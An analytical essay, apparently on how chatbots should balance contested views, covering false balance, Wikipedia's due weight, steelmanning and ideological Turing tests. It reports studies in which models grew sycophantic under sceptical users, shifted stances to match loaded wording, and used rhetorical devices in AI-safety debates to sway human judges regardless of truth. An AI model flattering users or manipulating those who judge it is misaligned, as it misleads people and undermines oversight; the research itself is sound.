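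The effect was fairly small. When Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the distortion was too small to distinguish from chance. The comments may have made people feel there was more dispute without much changing their estimate of the numbers. In two of three experiments with film reviews, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. It was 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each quoted review before judging the film. That suggests the distortion grows when people pay attention to the quotations, as readers of a real article usually would.

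Similar results appear on climate change, which people feel more strongly about than fuel economy rules. Imundo (2021) found in three experiments that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that stating the expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to deniers. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because telling readers the size of a consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it.

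Explaining false balance to viewers may work better than giving the better-supported side more voices. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran three experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. Opponents of the vaccine did as much damage to viewers' attitudes when five supporters faced one opponent as when three faced three. Explaining the false-balance effect before the discussion did help, whether or not anybody rebutted the opponent, although Schmid and colleagues caution that this may only hold for highly educated people such as students. If the result carries over to written answers, one sentence explaining why a minority view appears might do more good than several extra paragraphs for the majority.

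### False balance in chatbots

Chatbots can make the same mistake as the BBC producers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes how, in February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but recognizing which questions call for balance is much harder.

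Sycophancy could make false balance worse, because a model might retreat from the evidence when a user sounds doubtful. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None retreated into false balance. On climate change, Meta's Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical as when the user was neutral. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths grew weaker under the same pressure. It also became less firm about basic climate facts over five rounds of increasingly sceptical messages. These models are much weaker than the ones most people now use, but the results show that a model that behaves well on one scientific topic, or in one short exchange, may not do so elsewhere.

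Models seem to treat some disputes over values differently from other questions. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models usually answered yes or no when told to, but tended to give balanced answers on abortion and LGBT rights. On scientific questions, models mostly repeat the mainstream view, and *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) attributes this to that view's dominance of technical writing on the internet. If so, models give weight to a view partly because people have written a lot about it. That works well for vaccines but could fail on an obscure subject where enthusiasts write more than experts do.

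### Three rules for dividing the space

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, enforced the Fairness Doctrine. Stations had to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The doctrine didn't require equal time for each view, though people often describe it that way, and a separate rule governed airtime for candidates. *AI's Political Architecture* explains that the doctrine existed partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce, so the market might not bring every relevant argument to the public. Critics said that the doctrine gave fringe views too much credit, and that stations avoided controversy for fear of having to give time to anyone who asked. The Commission repealed it partly because new technology had given Americans many other sources. Chatbots don't have limited airtime, but their developers face a similar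 temptation to avoid controversy, since refusing a topic is the easiest way to prevent complaints about balance.

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count. A minority view gets less space than the majority view, and the view of a tiny minority may get none outside an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't treat the planet's shape as an open question.

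A third rule would be to poll the public and give each view space according to its support. The table applies all three rules to four questions, using strictly equal space as the simplest version of the first rule.

| Question | Equal space | Weight by reliable sources | Weight by public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Half the answer goes to a discredited claim | A clear no, with a short history of the claim | The more people believe the claim, the more space it gets |
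| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Close to fair, but omits economists who are unsure | A divided profession, with the reasons for the division | Space follows the guesses of non-economists |
| Should abortion be legal? | A fair hearing for two sides, but not for views in between | Depends on whose moral views count as reliable | The main view changes from country to country |
| Do bacteria cause stomach ulcers? (asked in 1984) | Half the answer goes to a new theory that proved correct | A brief mention of the theory | Almost nothing, as few people had heard of it |

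British newspapers in effect gave equal space to both sides on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield speculated about a link between autism and the vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. His evidence was very weak, and science reporters mostly ignored it. Campaigners then took the story to journalists without scientific training and urged them to report both sides. By 2000, according to *A dangerous balancing act*, 10 percent of British science stories were about MMR, and people who weren't science journalists had written more than 80 percent of those.

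On the minimum wage, giving both sides equal space produces nearly the same balance as weighting them by how many sources support each. On Koehler's panel, 38 percent of economists agreed that a higher federal minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36 percent disagreed and 27 percent were uncertain. A two-sided answer would leave out the uncertain economists, even though "the evidence isn't clear" may be the most useful thing an economist can tell a reader. Public support for a higher minimum wage is a poor guide to its effect on employment, because many people favour it for other reasons.

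Giving each view space in proportion to its support among sources works poorly for abortion, because medical experts have no special authority on whether a foetus has a right to life. If most academics who write about abortion favour one side, that is some reason to read their arguments but very little reason to give the other side less space. Equal space works better, provided it also covers the view that abortion should be allowed in some circumstances but not others.

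Ulcers are the hardest case for weight by sources. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and stomach acid. Two researchers in Australia, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was involved. Few specialists believed them at first, but they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Equal space would have served readers well here, but it would also have given Wakefield half the answer. Both theories came from dissenting doctors who published in the *Lancet*, and a reader couldn't have told which was right from how confident or unpopular the doctors were. Other researchers could reproduce Marshall and Warren's results, but not Wakefield's. Weight by sources would have given the bacterial theory too little space at first, but its share would have grown as the new studies came in.

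No single rule works well for all four questions. Weighting by sources works best for factual questions, even allowing for the delay, and equal space is better for disputes over values. Public support is mainly useful for telling readers what other people think.

### The argument for giving verdicts

Many developers would rather have a chatbot describe a dispute than settle it. The argument that it should sometimes settle it has three steps:

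1. Some questions that the public argues about have well-supported answers.
2. Readers treat the structure of an answer as evidence about the state of the question.
3. Therefore, giving the sides equal treatment on such a question can mislead readers, even if every sentence is true.

The vaccine question alone is enough to establish the first premise. Koehler's experiments support the second, although the participants read comments from experts rather than answers from a chatbot. Terzian also argues that readers are often reasonable to draw this conclusion. Someone who can't assess climate data has to rely on signs of what experts think, and a respected broadcaster's decision to stage a debate is such a sign. The same reasoning probably applies to chatbots, since users may assume that their answers reflect the relevant research. If a chatbot gives each side a paragraph, users can reasonably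 infer that the research is divided.

The case for a chatbot giving a verdict applies only to questions with well-supported answers, so someone has to decide which questions those are.

### Who decides what is settled

Whoever makes that decision has considerable power and may get it wrong. A chatbot that dismissed the bacterial theory in 1984 would have repeated the mistake to everyone who asked, and might have made it harder for Marshall and Warren to get a hearing.

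Letting an official body decide isn't safe either. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. The CDC argued that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link. In *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, Pezzulo (2026) replies that no study can rule out every possibility, so the same reasoning would cast doubt on almost any denial. In *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, Seitz and Armour (August 2026) reported that research by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of a link. They also reported that the administration was carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which Trump had blamed for a rise in autism. A chatbot instructed to follow the CDC would have changed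 its answer even though the evidence had not changed.

These cases are good reasons not to rely on a single authority, but they don't justify treating every question as open. Calling a question open is also a judgement, and it can do harm. British parents read, wrongly, that scientists were divided over the MMR vaccine, and had to decide on that basis whether to vaccinate their children. A better response is to make verdicts easy to check and revise. A chatbot can say which evidence its verdict rests on, whether health agencies in several countries agree, and what findings would change the answer. When an agency reverses its position, the chatbot can report the reversal and say whether new research prompted it.

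*AI's Political Architecture* proposes a similar approach for developers. They would publicly explain when a model defaults to neutrality, when it states a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Outside organizations would check that these explanations are clear, without requiring every company to resolve hard questions in the same way. The approach would preserve some variety among chatbots, which matters if one is wrong, and make political pressure easier to notice, including pressure from governments that demand AI that is "unbiased" by their own definition.

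### Firm on facts and divided on values

When a question mixes facts and values, a good answer often needs to give a verdict and a balanced account together. Asked whether schools should require the measles vaccine, a chatbot could reply:

Large studies in several countries have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism. Two doses prevent nearly all cases of measles, and babies too young for the vaccine depend on the people around them being immune. People who accept all of this still disagree about whether schools should require the vaccine. Supporters think a parent's right to choose ends where the choice endangers other people's children. Opponents think the state should persuade parents rather than overrule them on a medical decision, even if persuasion protects fewer children. How many fewer depends on how many parents would refuse, which is hard to predict and varies from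 place to place.

The first two sentences give the autism claim no more support than the evidence does. The middle gives a reason for each side, at similar length, and the last sentence identifies a factual question that is still uncertain. Researchers could check the opening against the medical literature and use maximum equal approval only for the sentences about values.

Some readers would still object. A few would dislike any respectful account of the other side, as some participants did in the study by Stray and colleagues. A parent who opposes the requirement for fear of autism would find their main reason rejected and a different one attributed to their side. The chatbot could add that fear of autism is one reason some parents object, and that the evidence doesn't support it. That would describe the opposition more accurately without giving the claim more weight, though it probably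 wouldn't win that parent's approval.

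## Steelmanning, or stating the strongest case for a view

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a dispute don't know even that side well, because they can't say why it is better than the alternative. He thought they need to hear opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher who summarizes and then refutes them. Where no such opponents exist, Mill wanted people to imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could find. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the arguments are on one side.

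Later in the same chapter, Mill wished for a "contrivance" that would make learners feel the difficulties of a question as keenly as if a convinced opponent were pressing them. A language model might do this, since it can argue for almost any position on request. It is less clear whether it argues well enough, and whether reading its arguments helps people judge the question.

### Straw men, charity and Rapoport's rules

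Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of a view, whether or not one holds it. The name reverses the older term "straw man", an argument that a speaker attributes to an opponent because it is easy to refute. Someone who claims that supporters of rent control want landlords to house people for free is attacking a straw man.

Under the principle of charity, a listener should interpret an ambiguous remark in the most rational way the speaker could have meant it. A steelman may also include arguments that the speaker never thought of.

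The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended a stricter discipline in the book *Intuition Pumps*, which The Marginalian (2014) excerpted, and credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The rules, which the blog post *Tools for Thinking* (2014) quotes in full, ask a critic to do four things in order:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
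2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything learned from the other person.
4. Only then criticize.

Under Rapoport's first rule, the person who holds a view decides whether a restatement of it is good enough. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that writers almost never follow the rule and that the effort isn't always worthwhile. But when they do follow it, readers who want a quick impression of an unfamiliar debate save a lot of time. Many people who ask a chatbot about a contested question are in that position.

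### Four meanings of "strongest"

An argument can be strong because the evidence supports it, because its logic is sound, because it persuades outsiders, or because it captures what adherents really believe. These often come apart. Here is one sentence of each kind in favour of rent control:

- Best supported by evidence: after San Francisco extended rent control to small, older apartment buildings in 1994, tenants in those buildings became more likely to stay in their homes.
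- Most logically sound: because moving is expensive, a landlord can charge a sitting tenant more than a newcomer would pay for the same flat, and a cap at the newcomer's rent would prevent this.
- Most persuasive to outsiders: a retired nurse who has paid her rent on time for thirty years shouldn't lose her home because an investment fund bought the building.
- Most faithful to adherents: a home is not an investment like any other, and people who have built their lives in a neighbourhood have a stronger claim to it than whoever owns the deeds.

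The San Francisco sentence is true, but economists who studied the change also found that landlords converted or redeveloped some of the buildings, which left fewer flats to rent and probably raised rents across the city. The argument about moving costs is hard to fault, but it justifies a much weaker policy than most campaigners want. The nurse's story would persuade many people who had never thought about the subject, but it gives no reason to prefer rent control to a housing allowance. The argument about neighbourhoods may not persuade an economist who cares mainly about how many homes get built.

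Mill asked for the most persuasive version of a view and for advocates who sincerely hold it, presumably expecting the two to go together. Sincere advocates often don't give the most persuasive arguments, so a chatbot has to choose which arguments to present, and the right choice depends on the question. Someone deciding how to vote on rent control needs the best evidence and the soundest reasoning, while someone who wants to know why their sister supports it needs her reasons, even if better ones exist. Persuasiveness is a poor target in either case, because the nurse's story is persuasive without any evidence, and models instructed to persuade tend to become less accurate.

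### How a model can draft both cases

Asking a chatbot for both sides in one reply is quick, but a longer, five-step procedure is more likely to produce a strong case for each.

1. Write separate drafts. Two runs of the model receive the same precisely worded proposition, one to defend it and one to oppose it, and neither sees the other's work. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) used a prompt that could be adapted for this. It asked for arguments from five ideological traditions on an assigned side, and told the model to use each tradition's genuine reasoning even when the combination was unusual. A conservative case for rent control would then be about settled communities, rather than a left-wing argument in conservative vocabulary. The usual failure is generic points. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which had models write essays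 on debate questions that human commentators had also answered, concluded that models flatten public debate.

2. Find the best advocates. The model searches for essays, testimony and legal briefs by people who hold the view, and rebuilds the draft around their arguments. Here the danger is invented evidence, such as a study that doesn't exist or a claim that a real campaigner never made. Requiring a link and the exact supporting passage for every factual claim makes inventions much easier to catch.

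3. Have each side criticize the other. Each run reads the opposing draft and lists its weakest claims. Models can be too agreeable for this job. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a consistent line.

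4. Revise. Each run answers the criticisms or drops the claims it can't defend. Too much revision cleans up a view until nobody holds it. A case for rent control that surrendered every disputed claim might end up defending only the cap at a newcomer's rent, which would disappoint nearly everyone who campaigns for rent control.

5. Check the facts. A person, or a run of the model that wrote neither draft, compares each claim with its source. Checking sentence by sentence can miss a selective case. The sentence about San Francisco would pass, so the checker also has to look for what else the source found.

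The study by Stray and colleagues used a much shorter version of this procedure to produce its balanced answers. Both sides already liked those answers, so the extra steps are worthwhile only if they make the answers more accurate or more faithful.

Even with identical instructions, the two drafts may not be equally good. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they favour. If a model leans towards rent control, its case against it may be competent but less persuasive, and the reader would have no way of knowing.

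### Whether two opposed cases help people judge

Most experiments on how hearing two opposed arguments affects people trying to settle a factual question come from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposal in that research is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

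*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, and experts had already checked those claims against scientific papers. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, then answered again after three rounds of argument from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both conditions.

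Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as part of experiments with 507 people. Each person judged one exchange about an obscure scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Participants | Two opposed debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
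| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

In the COVID-19 study, participants were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was under 5 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit came from participants keeping answers that were already right. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

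Participants' confidence ratings were also more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, but only slightly better than rating every answer fifty-fifty. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, while fifty-fifty ratings would have scored 0.25.

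These comparisons overstate debate's advantage, because the single adviser was so often wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' detailed results, participants were right at the end of about 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 37 percent when it didn't. If those rates held, participants would do better with a single adviser than with a debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70 percent of the time. A good chatbot should easily be that accurate on well-studied questions, which is another reason for it to give verdicts on them. Two opposed cases are more valuable when the evidence is unsettled or when readers have good reason to distrust the adviser.

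Carro and colleagues' results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The debate group started well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce and finished only a little above it. Participants who read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one got 58.4 percent right, which was not reliably better than guessing. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other gave no added benefit.

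Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report in their review that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text without full access to it. But debate beat a single adviser in studies where the debaters could draw on a source the judge couldn't see. Two opposed cases probably help most when they bring the reader new information, so searching for real advocates and their evidence may matter more than polishing the drafts.

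All these questions had right answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about disputes over values, such as whether long-standing tenants have a stronger claim to a neighbourhood than its owners. Researchers could still test whether reading both cases helps people notice which facts would change their minds.

### When steelmanning replaces listening

Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people use steelmanning far too often. What someone believes is a factual question, and replacing their belief with a better one makes that question harder to answer. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds that steelman versions of his arguments rarely resemble his views. Bensinger would prefer that people try to pass each other's ideological Turing test by describing a view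 as well as its supporters do.

A reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, argues that people in a discussion usually want to learn about the world rather than about each other. If a criticism of rent control has a flaw that is easy to fix, refuting the flawed version teaches nobody anything. Programmers routinely improve a colleague's suggestion before accepting it, and nobody takes offence. The reply admits that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse.

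In a comment on *On the Contrary*, a reader explains that this happens because people leave out reasons that seem too obvious to mention or take too long to explain, and an outsider then strengthens only the reasons they heard. A tenants' organizer might not mention that moving would force children to change schools, because everyone in the building already knows it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments on *ITT-passing and civility are good*, Bensinger agrees that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides. Other commenters suggest steelmanning positions rather than people, which seems right. A chatbot can do this by labelling its arguments. It can write "Tenants' groups usually argue" before a description that those groups could check, and "a stronger argument, which few campaigners make" before a steelman.

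Another comment describes a debate website whose moderators interpreted the principle of charity as forbidding cynical arguments, which ruled out some questions about corruption and motives. Many voters think that politicians oppose rent control because landlords fund their campaigns. A chatbot that left this out for the sake of politeness would misrepresent those voters' views, though it should also indicate whether there is evidence for the accusation.

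### Strong cases for harmful views

A good argument for a harmful position may persuade people. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested a system prompt that accepts most of this risk. The prompt instructs the model to give the best case that a position's defenders would give, and to refuse on grounds of harm only for very extreme positions, such as those advocating targeted political violence. The model must end each case with opposing views or factual disputes.

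Mill answered the worry by arguing that people who have never had to defend a belief can lose it at the first plausible objection. The COVID-19 study suggests that this is a real danger. When a lone adviser argued for a false claim, only 49 percent of participants who had started with the right answer kept it. People will hear such arguments elsewhere, so it may be better for them to hear them where someone also offers a rebuttal. A chatbot that makes a strong case for a doubtful claim should include the rebuttal in the same reply, because many users won't ask for it.

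This doesn't necessarily conflict with Koehler's finding that a comment from each side made a nearly unanimous panel of economists look more divided. Koehler's economists never answered each other, and he measured how much agreement people saw rather than whether they could pick out the truth. A reader could become better at spotting a false claim and still overestimate how many experts believe it. When the evidence clearly favours one side, a chatbot should therefore also say so. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, the most useful steelman probably explains why sensible parents came to believe it, then gives the evidence that they were mistaken.

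### When the better rhetoric wins

Mill hoped that opposing opinions would be defended with "equal talent and energy". If they aren't, readers may side with the better writer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early framing of the case, logical fallacies, jargon, or a longer speech with one extra supporting reason. The facts of the story stayed the same.

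The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which devices worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, only 30 percent of participants could identify the side using the device, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

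Speaking order may matter too. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit went first, and 41 percent when it went second. However, the study used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so some of the gap could be because some stories were easier than others.

A designer can remove some of these advantages by giving both drafts the same length and plain style, and by varying which comes first. Prompting readers to look at the evidence may also help. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others, though they may simply have been more careful readers.

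Disputes over values have no agreed answer to check readers' conclusions against, but researchers could still test how much the quality of the writing sways readers. They could give one group a plain version of the case for rent control and another group a polished version with the same arguments. Both groups would also read the same case against it. If the polished version won more support, readers would be responding partly to the prose.

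## The ideological Turing test as a check on fair description

A language model can write a competent case for rent control that no tenants' organizer would recognize as their own. Rapoport's first rule guards against this by making adherents the judges, but it covers one conversation at a time and produces no score. The ideological Turing test turns the same idea into an experiment. It is based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the ideological version, the judges hold a particular view and try to tell who shares it and who is pretending.

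### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib in June 2011. He was answering Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen to them, whereas conservatives can't do the same for liberals. As an example of what conservatives come up with, Krugman mentioned the idea that liberals like trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Caplan doubted that liberals understood their opponents any better, but he agreed that being able to state an opposing view well is a sign of wisdom and objectivity. He suggested a way to settle the matter:

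1. Caplan joins a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have doctorates in social science.
2. Liberal readers question all six for an hour.
3. The readers vote on which of the six isn't really a liberal.
4. Krugman does the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting.

Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. He set no pass mark, and the choice of one matters. A pretender whom 40 percent of voters identify has fooled most of them but still stands out, since random voting would identify the pretender only one time in six.

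He also wanted to compare people in similar roles, rather than a liberal professor with a conservative entertainer. He based his own confidence on the economics curriculum, pointing out that students have to learn Keynesian arguments for government intervention but can get a doctorate without learning any libertarian ones. One of his readers suggested that people with minority views always have this advantage, because the majority's views surround them.

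### How people do when they take the test

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a version of the test without questions. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so about half had to lie. Writers who convinced most readers received a bonus. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and earned money for correctly guessing which were real. According to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the readers did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates.

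This is good news about mutual understanding, but the test was easy. Most Americans know which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration, and 100 words leave little room for mistakes. One reader of the study objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican" and that a paragraph is not much harder, whereas Turing's judges could ask questions. A statistical program could also tell the real statements from the fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so the fakes contained clues that human readers missed.

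Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), at the University of Sheffield, used ratings instead of guesses in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of the disputes over Brexit, COVID-19 vaccination and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons for their own side and three imitating an opponent's. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side had written what, rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7. An imitation met the absolute criterion if a real adherent chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative criterion if the adherent's rating was at least as high as the average for adherents' own reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

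| Writers | Side they imitated | Absolute criterion | Relative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | Remainers | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 44% | 66% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |

The non-vegan raters were lukewarm about everybody's reasons, which makes vegans look like poor mimics by the absolute criterion. Genuine non-vegan reasons averaged only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could therefore meet the relative criterion even if no rater agreed with it. Once Brand and colleagues allowed for such differences between raters, neither side of any dispute was reliably better at imitating the other, which counts against the idea that minorities have an advantage.

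Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before raters saw them, putting each one into the first person and removing insults. A sneer about idiots who expect the vaccine to make them magnetic, for example, became a plain statement by someone who expected to become magnetic. The researchers had to hide which side each writer was on, but the edits also removed contempt, one of the signs that would normally expose a pretender.

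People who passed tended to judge their opponents less harshly. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 percent of those who met the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who didn't. By the relative criterion, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. The larger gap probably arose because non-vegans met the absolute criterion more than twice as often as vegans, and presumably few non-vegans think vegans are immoral. The researchers had no such ratings for vaccination. People who read more about an issue, or argued about it more often, did no better at the test.

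Other experiments have been less encouraging. Mike Yeomans, in *The straw man effect* (2022), rewarded Americans for describing the most common arguments for and against Obamacare. Participants had only limited success in simulating their opponents, and their imitations were milder than the real arguments. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side but not the other side. An experiment from 1972, which Caplan described on Econlib (2013), found the opposite error. Students who supported the Vietnam War were shown 40 statements that its opponents had written on their behalf, and rejected 16 as too extreme. They also rejected 11 of 40 statements by fellow supporters. Since real adherents don't always pass, a test needs genuine statements for comparison.

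The experiment closest to Caplan's chat room is by Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*. They had 203 participants, mostly students, argue either their own side or the opposite one, some in live anonymous debates and others in writing. Judges then tried to identify who was arguing against their own views. Arguing the opposite side made people feel warmer towards their opponents, and among debaters the effect was still detectable about two weeks later. But participants who convinced the judges changed no more than those who didn't, so preparing for the test may do people good whether or not they pass it.

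### Three versions for a language model

Anthropic has made passing the ideological Turing test a goal for its models, but a model could take at least three different tests under that name:

- Imitation: adherents read texts by the model and by real adherents, and can't tell them apart.
- Endorsement: adherents read the model's statement of their view and say that it puts the view well, even if they know a machine wrote it.
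- Interactive: adherents question the model, and it answers their follow-up questions as they would.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ran an early test similar to the imitation version in *Out of One, Many*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents, such as a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, and had it list four words describing each party's supporters. The 2,873 people who judged the lists took 61.7 percent of the human ones and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be written by people. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, trained a small Meta model on partisan Reddit threads. Its replies scored 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, against 3.71 for real ones, but only 16 people rated them. In both studies the judges decided whether a text seemed human, which isn't the same as deciding whether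 its writer believed it.

When a model writes the essay, it is hard to judge how well it represents a view separately from whether it sounds human. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) found that human and AI text still differ. A conservative judge might therefore reject a model's essay for sounding like a chatbot, even if it gives only reasons that conservatives give. To avoid this, researchers could have one person rewrite all the texts in the same plain style, or compare the model with human pretenders as well as with real adherents.

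The endorsement version restates Rapoport's first rule and is similar to the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it directly. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. A model then wrote its own version of each opinion, which the writer could edit. Writers preferred the model's version in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. Most writers preferred the model's version even when it received only a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly they agreed with the proposal and had to generate the reasons itself.

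This suggests that current models can state many people's views in a way those people accept. But when separate readers compared the paragraphs, they rated the opinions behind the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, yet warning them about the problem made no reliable difference to how often they chose the AI version. So people can endorse a statement of their view that misleads others about it, and a good test would also measure what outsiders conclude from the text.

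Evidence on the interactive version is thinner. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but they were not judging its political views. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) came closer to measuring belief. Human partisans rated headlines that suited their own side as more accurate than headlines that suited the other side. When answering as those partisans, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 showed 86 percent of that gap, Google's Gemma showed 36 percent and Meta's Llama showed none. The responses were ratings on a fixed scale, so nobody could ask for the reasons behind them.

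Another problem with live questioning is that the judge's wording may give away the answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models shifted their stance to suit the wording of a question, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when the question used one side's vocabulary instead of the other's. A loaded premise moved them by 1.14 points. A conservative judge who asks about the "death tax" might get a conservative answer from a model that is only following the phrase. Judges could guard against this by putting some questions in their opponents' terms. A real adherent would often object to the wording, so judges could spot a model that accepted it.

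No published study appears to have tested whether adherents of an ideology can pick out a language model posing as one of them, either from its writing (the imitation version) or by questioning it (the interactive version). The evidence on endorsement comes from people judging versions of their own individual opinions. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock included ideological Turing tests in their Manifund grant proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, but their 2026 progress report describes other experiments.

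### What a score near 50 percent proves

Suppose somebody runs the imitation version. Half the texts come from real adherents and half from a model, and the judges are right in 212 of 400 guesses, or 53 percent. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true accuracy rates that fit this result, is

0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 400) = 0.53 ± 0.049

or about 48 to 58 percent. The interval includes 50 percent, which is what guessing would produce, and a researcher might announce that the model had passed.

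But the interval also includes accuracy rates close to 58 percent. If judges recognize a share k of the texts and guess at random on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2. At 58 percent accuracy, k is 0.16, which means judges recognize about one text in six. The study therefore doesn't settle whether judges can tell the texts apart.

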